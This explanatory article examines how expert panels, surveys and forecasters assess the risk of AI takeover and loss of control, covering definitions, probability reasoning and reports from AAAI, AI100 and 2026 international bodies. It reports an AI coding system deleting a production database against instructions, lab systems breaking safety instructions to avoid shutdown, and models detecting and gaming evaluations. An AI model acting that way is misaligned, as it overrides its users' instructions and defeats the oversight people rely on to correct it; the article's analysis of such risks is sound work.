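# Expert Panels and Public Assessments of AI Takeover Risk: How to Judge the Claims

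## What does it mean to say that AI could overthrow human institutions?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence systems gain power over human institutions, such as governments, armies and companies, against people's will and in a way that people cannot readily reverse. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, recounts that Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early years of computing and that recent improvements in AI have revived it. Scientific panels, survey researchers, forecasters and individual scientists have since published judgments of how likely a takeover is. Some experts call it implausible, while at least one prominent researcher puts the chance at roughly one in ten within a year. These judgments differ partly because people disagree about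 AI and partly because they use the same words for different events.

The worry is about general-purpose AI systems, which can do a wide variety of tasks and, increasingly, carry them out with little supervision. Developers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so a system can pick up goals that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual argument for why misalignment might lead to a struggle over power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, so a sufficiently goal-directed system would tend to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist correction, whatever its goal. Sceptics reply that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that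 monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### Six outcomes that often share a name

| Outcome | What happens | Do people die? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No human beings remain | Everyone |
| Permanent disempowerment | Humanity loses for good the ability to decide its own future | Not necessarily |
| Active loss of control | AI systems evade or resist oversight, and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly | Not necessarily |
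| Gradual loss of control | People rely on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them or take them back | Not necessarily |
| Mass-death catastrophe | A very large number of people die, short of extinction | Yes, with or without any loss of control |
| Smaller harm event | An AI system causes damage or injury that people can contain | Sometimes |

A takeover is the most extreme form of active loss of control. A program that copied itself across the internet faster than anyone could delete it would be out of control but would not govern anything. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, explained what he meant by takeover in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and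 that a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, but their deaths are not part of the definition.

Extinction needs the same care, because much of the literature discusses "existential" risk instead. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites the standard definition, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a threat of premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. An existential-risk figure therefore includes futures in which billions of people are alive but have no say, and a newspaper that translates "existential" as "extinction" changes the claim. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves considers defining existential catastrophe simply as human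 extinction. Greaves rejects that definition, partly because humanity will die out some day in any case, so extinction alone cannot be what makes an event a catastrophe.

Humans could lose control of their institutions gradually, without an AI rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on them as workers, customers and taxpayers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. A company that keeps a human in every decision falls behind competitors that don't, and the winners can spend their gains on influencing politics and culture, which weakens whatever might have slowed them down. In the mild form of this process, people stay comfortable or even grow richer while their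 share of economic decisions shrinks towards zero; in the severe form, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes the supposed result as a drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

Whether gradual disempowerment counts as an "overthrow" depends on the definition, which also affects the numbers. A survey question about disempowerment covers the gradual kind, but Bengio and colleagues set it aside in their chapter on loss of control, and Uuk and colleagues leave it out of their evidence review.

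Definitions differ even for active loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the two that had been through the widest consultation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The first International AI Safety Report, from 2025, required that there be no clear path to regaining control; the 2026 edition requires that regaining it be impossible or extremely costly. In one real incident, an AI coding system wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European wording, because users could not reliably direct the system, but not under the report's, because they easily regained control. Two people can therefore disagree about whether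 loss of control has ever occurred and both be right by their own definitions.

Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion, a figure they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level emergencies. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, but people can still stop it, though doing so may require great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as extinction would be.

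"Catastrophe" is the word whose meaning varies most. California's Senate Bill 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law's lower category, the "critical safety incident", includes a loss of control that injures one person. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or some 800 million people today. The Californian definition also covers cases where an AI system gives a person expert help with a biological weapon, so someone could consistently rate the danger of catastrophe high and the danger of takeover close to zero.

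### The four parts of a claim

Any claim about AI risk has an outcome, a time limit, a set of conditions and a probability. People who quote these claims tend to keep the outcome and the probability but drop the time limit and the conditions. Christiano's statements of November 2026 show how much this can leave out. Within about a week, he gave four different estimates without contradicting himself. The first comes from the Toronto lecture, and the other three come from *Paul Christiano*, the interview that Patel (2026) published on 16 November.

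| Outcome | Time limit | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Three years | Development continues as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
| AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed ahead without precautions that would slow them | Significantly more than 10% |
| Superintelligence exists | One year | Current trajectory, no slowing | Perhaps one in three |

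The last row is a claim about capability, namely that AI systems much better than humans at almost everything will exist. Patel's title for the interview described AIs that "can overthrow the government" as possibly 12 months away, which a hurried reader could mistake for a one-in-three forecast that AIs will overthrow it. Dividing the 10% by the one-third would not show how dangerous Christiano thinks superintelligence would be, because the one-third assumes that nobody slows down, while the 10% presumably allows for the chance that somebody does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported the higher figure for an unrestrained race and that Christiano spoke as a private citizen, but the headline included neither fact.

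Survey designers can deliberately vary the parts of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, gave each participant one of three questions. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another narrowed the cause to human inability to control AI systems. The third kept the broad cause and added a 100-year limit. All three combined extinction and disempowerment, so the answers cannot show how many respondents expected people to die.

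An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a researcher gives a 50% chance that a certain powerful kind of AI arrives by 2040. If it arrives, she sees a 10% chance that people lose control of it. If they lose control, she sees a 20% chance that humanity goes extinct. The last two figures are conditional forecasts: probabilities given on the assumption that something else happens first. To get the probability of the whole chain, she multiplies:

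- loss of control, if the powerful AI arrives: 10%
- loss of control of a powerful AI that arrives by 2040: 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%
- extinction following from that: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1%

She can truthfully report any of the three. An interviewer who wants to alarm people can quote the 10%, and one who wants to reassure them can say she is 99% sure humanity will survive. But the 99% doesn't cover AI that arrives after 2040, for which she has given no figure. A colleague who says "1%" may agree with her exactly or may think her estimate is ten times too high, and nobody can tell which without the other parts of both claims.

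People can drop the time limit from a reassuring claim as easily as from an alarming one. Without the word "now", the claim "AI poses no threat of takeover now" covers all future systems as well as existing ones. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. That claim applies only to the systems that existed then, so it needs checking again with each new generation of models.

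Verdicts expressed in words can also be misread. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that might contribute to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". By their definition, this means that some evidence points towards the risk but has serious weaknesses, chiefly that results from artificial tests may not carry over to real use. The phrase describes the state of the evidence, so it would be wrong to read it either as a low probability or as confirmation of the danger. They also state that their finding rests on systems available up to mid-2025 and does not limit what may be true of more capable ones.

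### Five kinds of public assessment

The assessments reach the public in five forms. A consensus panel is a group appointed to write one agreed text on a scientific question. The result is usually a description in words that outside reviewers have checked. An opinion survey asks many people the same questions separately and reports the spread of their answers.

Structured elicitation also collects individual judgments, usually as probabilities, but follows a set procedure designed to make people think harder than they would when answering a questionnaire. In the Delphi method, for instance, experts answer anonymously over several rounds. They read each other's reasons and may revise their answers.

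In a forecasting tournament, participants compete for rewards by giving the most accurate probabilities. Many tournaments recruit superforecasters, people who forecast well in earlier contests, mostly on geopolitical questions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which superforecasters and subject specialists debated threats to humanity for four months.

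The last form is the individual or signed statement, such as a lecture, interview or open letter. It can appear quickly, and a single author can say exactly what they believe. But signatories of a joint letter have agreed only to its wording, and may assign very different probabilities to an AI takeover.

### Terms for reading the numbers

Surveys and tournaments report group answers as a median or a mean. The median is the middle answer when they are ranked, and the mean is their sum divided by the number of people. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% but the mean is 16%, because the one very high answer raises the mean without changing the median. Real answers about AI are lopsided in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a survey question to which AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a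 claim about what "the average expert" says could refer to either figure.

A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. For example, an insurer prices fire insurance by counting past fires. No AI takeover has happened, so a forecaster who wants a base rate has to use the rate of events that seem similar, and people disagree about which events those are.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events and about ten of them happen, she is well calibrated at that level. But a well-calibrated forecast isn't necessarily useful. Someone who gives the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

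A scoring rule grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The commonest is the Brier score, which for one yes-or-no question is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all her questions, and answering 50% to everything always earns 0.25.

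Because the score squares errors, forecasters can expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Suppose one of ten events occurs. A forecaster who gave each event a 10% chance would score 0.09 on average, where lower is better. She would have scored 0.13 if she had said 30%, and about 0.098 if she had said 1%. The true frequency scores best, but its advantage over 1% is less than a hundredth of a point, so telling a 10% forecaster from a 1% forecaster takes many questions with known outcomes. Whether a takeover will happen by 2040 is a single question, and it can be resolved before then only if one happens.

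## What have scientific panels concluded about losing control of AI?

In 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers suggested telling the public that large-scale loss of control was unlikely. In 2026 a United Nations panel told governments that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems were lacking. The difference partly reflects a reversal of opinion, but the panels were also answering different questions. Some asked whether danger was close, some asked what existing systems could do, and the UN panel asked mainly what safety methods could guarantee. None of the passages quoted below includes a numerical probability.

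### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is the oldest scientific society in the field. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the well-known researchers Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. The terms of reference required the panel to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and to address the myths and "potential realities" behind people's anxieties.

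Members worked in three groups, one of which dealt with control. After several months of discussion by email and phone, many of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. The chairs liked the symbolism but thought the situations were very different. The biologists had met during a moratorium on research in their field, whereas AI researchers called their progress somewhat disappointing.

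In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers would begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves, and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The group working on control suggested telling people outside the field about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Members still saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems.

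The summary is weak evidence. Horvitz and Selman gave no count, so "overall" could describe a nearly unanimous panel or one with a sizeable minority. They also left out the reasons for the scepticism, although the panel wanted scientists to share those reasons with the public. The panel proposed reassuring people about an "intelligence explosion" even though some members wanted more research to define the term better, which would help people judge how likely one was. The chairs called their text an interim report, and AAAI's page on the panel doesn't link to a final one.

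### The Stanford report of 2016

Reactions to the AAAI panel led Horvitz to design a much longer project, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), at Stanford University. According to GeekWire, a gift from Horvitz and his wife, Mary, funds it. A standing committee recruits a new study panel roughly every five years to assess the state of AI and its influence on society.

*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the first panel. Barbara Grosz of Harvard chaired the standing committee, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the 17-member panel, which included AI researchers from universities and companies as well as scholars of law, policy and economics. Grosz and five of the panel's members, including Stone, had sat on the AAAI panel.

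The committee asked the panel to assess how AI might affect daily life in North American cities by 2030. Members chose topics in online sessions, drafted the text in a single day in February 2016, revised it over the following months and met again in July to pick out the main messages. They deliberately gave little weight to positions they considered too optimistic or pessimistic, because they wanted a "balanced and sober assessment" by people central to the field. Grosz and Stone acknowledged that the tight schedule had made the panel less varied in region and discipline than they wanted.

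The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), became known for finding "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel added that nobody had developed machines with lasting goals of their own, or was likely to "in the near future". Both statements are about the short term, so someone who expected a serious danger in 2050 could have agreed with them.

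AI100's *Overview*, in the introductory part of the report, goes much further. It contrasts reality with the movies and adds that "no race of superhuman robots" is "on the horizon or probably even possible". Unlike "on the horizon", which is again about timing, "probably even possible" has no time limit. The main body of the report examined eight areas of city life, such as transport, health care and education, but none was about keeping control of AI. The panel's boldest claim was therefore on a subject outside its assignment.

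Several later accounts dropped the qualification. Digital Trends kept the word "imminent" in its text, but its headline, *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*, applied a finding about the near future to a whole generation of machines. By 2021, the blog A/UK summarised the 2016 finding as "no threat to humanity".

Two scientists objected as soon as the report came out, in an MIT Technology Review article that gotcha! reposted as *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, agreed with the panel about the opportunities but thought it might have been too hasty in dismissing risks from unforeseen technological shifts. He also called the claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible controversial. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author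 of the most widely used AI textbook, accepted the "imminent" sentence as written. But he objected that by dismissing people who had raised long-term concerns, the panel implied there was no long-term risk.

Russell returned to the subject three years later in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He pointed out that the panel had offered no argument or evidence that superhuman AI was impossible, and compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He also argued that a risk can be worth worrying about even if it is "not imminent". If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take.

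The panel had defenders. Oren Etzioni, one of its members, said in the MIT Technology Review article that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". The roboticist Ronald Arkin welcomed a more sober assessment after what he considered a barrage of doom. Russell's reading of the robot sentence is somewhat uncharitable, since "a race of superhuman robots" like those in films is a narrower idea than superhuman AI. But Grosz and Stone made a broader claim in 2018, when they wrote that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". Etzioni's point about data applies to both sides, because the panel had no data showing that such machines were impossible.

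Russell suspected that the sentence came from tribal loyalty, with AI researchers defending their field against a perceived attack. The panel did worry about public opposition, and warned that poorly informed regulation could stifle innovation. But Russell also had an interest, because he had announced a new research centre on keeping AI compatible with human aims in the week the report appeared. Neither motive shows who was right. The missing argument is a more serious problem, because readers can check for it without guessing at motives.

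### From 2017 to 2024

JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, similarly wrote in a January 2017 report for the Department of Defense that most computer scientists considered talk of existential threats from AI uninformed at best. It attributed this talk to predictions about artificial general intelligence, the attempt to build machines with the full range of human mental abilities, which it described as a small area within AI research. JASON was describing professional opinion and research directions at the time, not estimating what would happen if work on artificial general intelligence succeeded.

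The second AI100 panel reported in September 2021. Stone now chaired the standing committee, and Michael Littman of Brown University chaired the panel. The panel again had 17 members, but only one, the roboticist Julie Shah, had served on the first. AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) explains that the committee had brought in more expertise in ethics and the social sciences and had written a set of standing questions so that readers could compare future panels' answers.

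One of these questions concerned the most pressing dangers of AI. Near the beginning of its answer, which AI100 also published separately as *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021), the panel wrote that as AI systems become more capable and more deeply embedded in society, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". "Implications" are consequences, so the panel was describing how bad a loss of control would be and left open how likely it was. As one would expect from a question about "pressing" dangers, the rest of the answer is mostly about harms that had already begun, such as biased algorithms, disinformation and misplaced faith in technical fixes.

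The summary of this answer at the front of the report omits the sentence about control, so an official who read only the summaries would have learned about several dangers of AI but not that one. The 2021 panel also added notes to the 2016 report to show what had changed. Its note on the passage about superhuman robots concerns public safety technology and does not address the claim that such robots are probably impossible.

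In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, a cross-party group of legislators, published a report on large language models. The committee took evidence from experts and companies, then agreed its own conclusions. It considered it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. These judgements are easier to check than "overall skepticism" or "no cause for concern" because they state a likelihood and a time limit, but they do not cover anything after 2034.

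### The two international reports of 2026

World leaders who met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. This led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. For the second edition, published in February 2026, Bengio and colleagues formed a writing team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers serving as advisers, including Russell, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all supplied reviewers. The partial list of nominating countries includes China and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

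The advisory panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to adopt, so it would be wrong to say that 30 governments agreed to the findings.

Bengio and colleagues found that current systems showed only early signs of the abilities needed to escape control. That finding depends on tests, and they warned in the same report that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities "could go undetected before deployment". The reassuring part of the finding therefore rests on a method that Bengio and colleagues considered less reliable than a year earlier, though this does not show that current systems were more dangerous than they thought.

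The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and gave it a scientific, non-political mandate. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its text on 1 July 2026, ahead of a full report due in 2027. At the UN launch briefing, Ressa said that the members came from 37 countries, had taken up their posts in February and had written the text in about a month and a half.

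The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains the strongest language about control of any of these texts. The panel wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence of violations is accumulating. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. The panel noted that in laboratory settings, AI systems had broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

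The lack of a guarantee is compatible with almost any probability. Nobody can guarantee that a new employee will follow instructions either, but employers still hire people. The panel's second point, that violations already happen, is stronger evidence, but breaking an instruction is much less serious than escaping human control. An agent that deletes the wrong files has violated an instruction, but its owner can still switch it off.

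Elsewhere the panel wrote that as people give AI systems more freedom to act, the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents" grows significantly, and that existing oversight cannot adequately manage this. That phrase covers the escape of a single agent as well as a struggle over who runs the world. The panel also warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It followed this with the example of people with little expertise using AI for fraud, cyberattacks and biotechnology, and did not say that the catastrophic outcomes would include an AI takeover.

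Some of that addition came from the panel's own publicity. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio said that science currently offers no guarantee against "catastrophic harm" from more capable AI, whether the AI acts alone or malicious people use it. The report's "no scientific guarantees" sentence was about agents that violate instructions, so Bengio was describing a more serious outcome and also naming AI acting alone as a possible cause. His change strengthened the warning, much as dropping "imminent" from the 2016 sentence broadened its reassurance. Both versions may be true, but anyone quoting the panel should use the words that its 40 members approved.

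The February and July reports are consistent because they address different questions. One team judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape control, while the other judged that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

### How consensus writing works

A panel's mandate can shape its conclusions before anyone has looked at the evidence. The AAAI panel had to respond to public anxieties about control, so it addressed them directly. The 2016 panel had to imagine city life in 2030, which gave it no reason to study longer-term risks. It also excluded military uses. Bengio and colleagues covered only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and left out broader matters such as privacy and copyright. This is partly why loss of control takes up a larger share of their report.

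A panel's conclusions also depend on who appoints its members, since that choice determines which views are represented. AI100's committee recruited people who build or study AI for a living, and described the result as an insider's perspective. Governments nominated the advisers to the International AI Safety Report, but the chair's team wrote it. The panels also share members, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent panels would be. The AAAI panel and the 2016 AI100 panel had five members in common. Bengio led both international reports of 2026, and two senior advisers to the February report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, also sat on the UN panel.

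Drafting and review then remove whatever members cannot agree on. Ressa said at the launch that when 40 scientists have to agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. Numerical probabilities rarely stay in the text, because two people can agree that "the risk is growing" even if one believes it has grown from 0.1% to 0.2% and the other from 10% to 20%.

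The panels of 2026 also deliberately left out policy recommendations. Bengio told reporters that recommendations would make the UN panel's work "very politicized" and compromise the scientific evidence. The panel's report nonetheless calls AI agents a change that "demands action" and lists measures that would prepare societies for them.

Panel reports can miss recent developments because AI changes quickly. The figures in the UN report run only to May 2026, and Ressa remarked at the launch on 1 July that this already felt like a while ago. According to the report, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions meant to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. AI100 publishes every five years, so several generations of AI systems can be released and replaced between its reports.

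Most panels publish a disclaimer. The UN panel's text represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. (The panel described the agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "not unanimous".) Bengio and colleagues went further, writing that their report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including the chair. These disclaimers make agreement possible, but outsiders cannot attribute a particular sentence to a particular expert. They can accurately say that more than 100 experts contributed to a report that found something, but not that more than 100 experts believe it.

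### The evidence dilemma

Both 2026 reports describe an "evidence dilemma" for anyone deciding what to do about AI. Bengio and colleagues wrote that governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act before the evidence is in, but may leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The UN panel emphasized the danger of waiting, because it may be too late to decide by the time the evidence exists.

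The UN panel gave several reasons why evidence arrives late. Developers know far more about their systems than anyone else, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests during training. Many tests are now so easy that they can't distinguish a very capable model from an even better one. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test. AI agents are harder to assess than chatbots because they carry out long tasks with tools, and several agents working together can fail in ways that none of them would alone.

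The dilemma is real, but it doesn't establish which mistake is worse. "By the time we know, it may be too late" applies to every hypothetical danger, including those that never arrive. The strength of the argument depends on which errors people could undo. If a premature rule costs money but a legislature can repeal it, while a loss of control would be permanent, then acting early looks sensible even at a modest probability. If the rule would be hard to remove, or would take attention away from harms that are already happening, the case for acting early is weaker. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told governments at the launch, "do not wait". That was a politician's judgement about how to weigh these risks, which the panel had deliberately not made.

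One way to soften the dilemma is to agree on a response before the evidence arrives. In a foreword to the February report, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, mentioned "if-then" commitments of this kind. For instance, a developer promises that if a model shows a certain dangerous ability, it will not release the model without certain safeguards. Nobody has to prove beforehand that the ability is coming. But the promise takes effect only if tests detect the ability, so models that recognise tests are still a problem.

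### Do panels bury disagreement?

Critics argue that consensus reports dilute or conceal what experts really think, and the history of these panels offers some evidence for this. The 2016 panel set aside views it considered extreme without saying who held them or why they were wrong. In 2021 Littman's panel thanked Stone for finding "clever solutions to the not-uncommon differences of opinion" among contributors, but didn't say what those differences were. If the panel had split over how seriously to take loss of control, knowing about that split might have been more useful to a government than the single sentence the panel agreed on.

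Ressa defended the UN report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", meaning that members agreed on at least this much and some were more worried. On this view, dilution makes the report more credible, because it contains only claims that survived objections from people with very different backgrounds. Ressa also said that scientists from every region had looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". If so, their agreement is informative, since one might have expected their opinions to follow national interests.

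Negotiation removes contested reassurances as well as contested warnings, so describing the report as a floor is only partly right. A member who thought the danger exaggerated would also have had to compromise, and the agreed text may overstate that member's concern while understating someone else's. Ressa's description of the report as "the minimum we all agree on" is also stronger than the disclaimer, under which no member has to endorse every point.

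A panel can avoid much of this by reporting the disagreement, and the UN panel's mandate requires it to document "consensus and disagreements". The panel's treatment of jobs shows how useful this can be. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Instead of averaging the two results, which would have hidden the difference, the panel reported both and concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

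The panel's main passage on loss of control lists the weaknesses of current oversight, but it does not set out the views of researchers who think those weaknesses matter less, or explain what evidence would change either side's mind. The forty people on the panel had six weeks to write and may not have had time for this. The full report in 2027 could give the range of members' opinions alongside agreed wording such as "the risk grows significantly," so that readers can see how widely those opinions vary.

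## What do researchers, company insiders and the public say when asked?

Surveys report the probabilities that expert panels tend to negotiate out of their reports. The AI researchers who answered the longest-running survey gave a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the question, that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In early 2026, people who work on threats to humanity's survival gave a median of 25% for a similar outcome, and named individuals have given estimates as high as 99.99%. Some of this gap is real disagreement, but much of it probably comes from differences in who answered and how the question was phrased.

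### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, writes individually to researchers who have recently published at leading AI conferences. Its first survey, in 2016, drew 352 replies (a 21% response rate), and its second, in 2022, drew 738 (17%). For the third, in October 2023, AI Impacts expanded from two publication venues to six and offered participants $50. It received 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but does not seem to have published the results, so the newest available answers are more than three years old.

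Nearly everyone who took part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey answered two questions about very bad outcomes. For one, AI Impacts told participants to assume that machines will exist that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked about the long-run effects. For the other, it randomly assigned each participant one of three questions about extinction.

| Outcome in the question | 2022 median (mean) | 2023 median (mean) |
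|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% (15.7%) | 5% (16.2%) |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% (20.5%) | 10% (19.4%) |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | Not asked | 5% (14.4%) |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, assuming the machines exist | 5% (14%) | 5% (9%) |

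The second row should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the second row was higher in both years. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. A change of wording that should have lowered the median doubled it, so a reader shouldn't make much of the difference between 5% and 10% in surveys like these.

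None of the four questions is specifically about an AI takeover. The 2023 survey came closest with a list of eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median participant considered less likely than not. About 68% of the researchers thought that good outcomes from highly capable machines were more likely than bad ones, though 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

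Some researchers dislike the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, who declined to take part because some questions assume people will eventually build a machine capable of every task, which not every researcher believes. His objection is fair for the last row of the table, but the first three questions don't rely on that assumption, and their medians were at least as high. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it because the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. However, the question that did specify a cause got the highest answers.

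The low response rate is a bigger worry. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers who are unconcerned about AI may never have opened the survey, which would push the risk estimates up. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responds to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of people who answered one question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them. Participants who had barely thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, which would inflate the figures slightly. People whose first degree was from Asia also replied less often but gave higher risk estimates, which would lower the figures.

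These checks are reassuring, but they only compare people who replied with other people who replied. A firmer result comes from assuming that every researcher who didn't reply thinks the risk is zero. Only 15% of the pool replied, and between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome like extinction. Under that assumption, roughly 6–8% of the whole pool would still put the risk at 10% or more. This is enough to refute the claim that no serious AI researcher worries about extinction, but it doesn't establish that the typical researcher's estimate is 5%.

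### Other questions, other answers

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking about AI risk in terms of probabilities. They asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and only 3% named existential risk. This result does not support the headline of a blog post about the survey, Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), because each participant could name only one worry. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry more about disinformation, which is already here. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86% of participants said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

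In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the same team, answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That is also too strong, because the survey shows what researchers worry about *most*. According to Grace, the response rate was 4%, and the team apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace is criticising a rival survey, but a 4% response rate leaves plenty of room for bias in either direction.

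IFLScience's *A third of AI researchers think AI could cause catastrophic outcomes* describes an older survey in which 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "on the level of all-out nuclear war". Some of those who disagreed said they would have accepted milder wording, so the survey team thought 36% understated serious concern. But someone who thinks the chance is only 1% could reasonably agree that such a catastrophe is plausible.

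Researchers may have become more cautious since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what speed of progress would make participants most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. The two results suggest a shift but don't establish one, because AI Impacts did not offer stopping as an option and preferring a certain speed is different from supporting a policy. A proper comparison would also need the two surveys to have invited similar people and had similar response rates.

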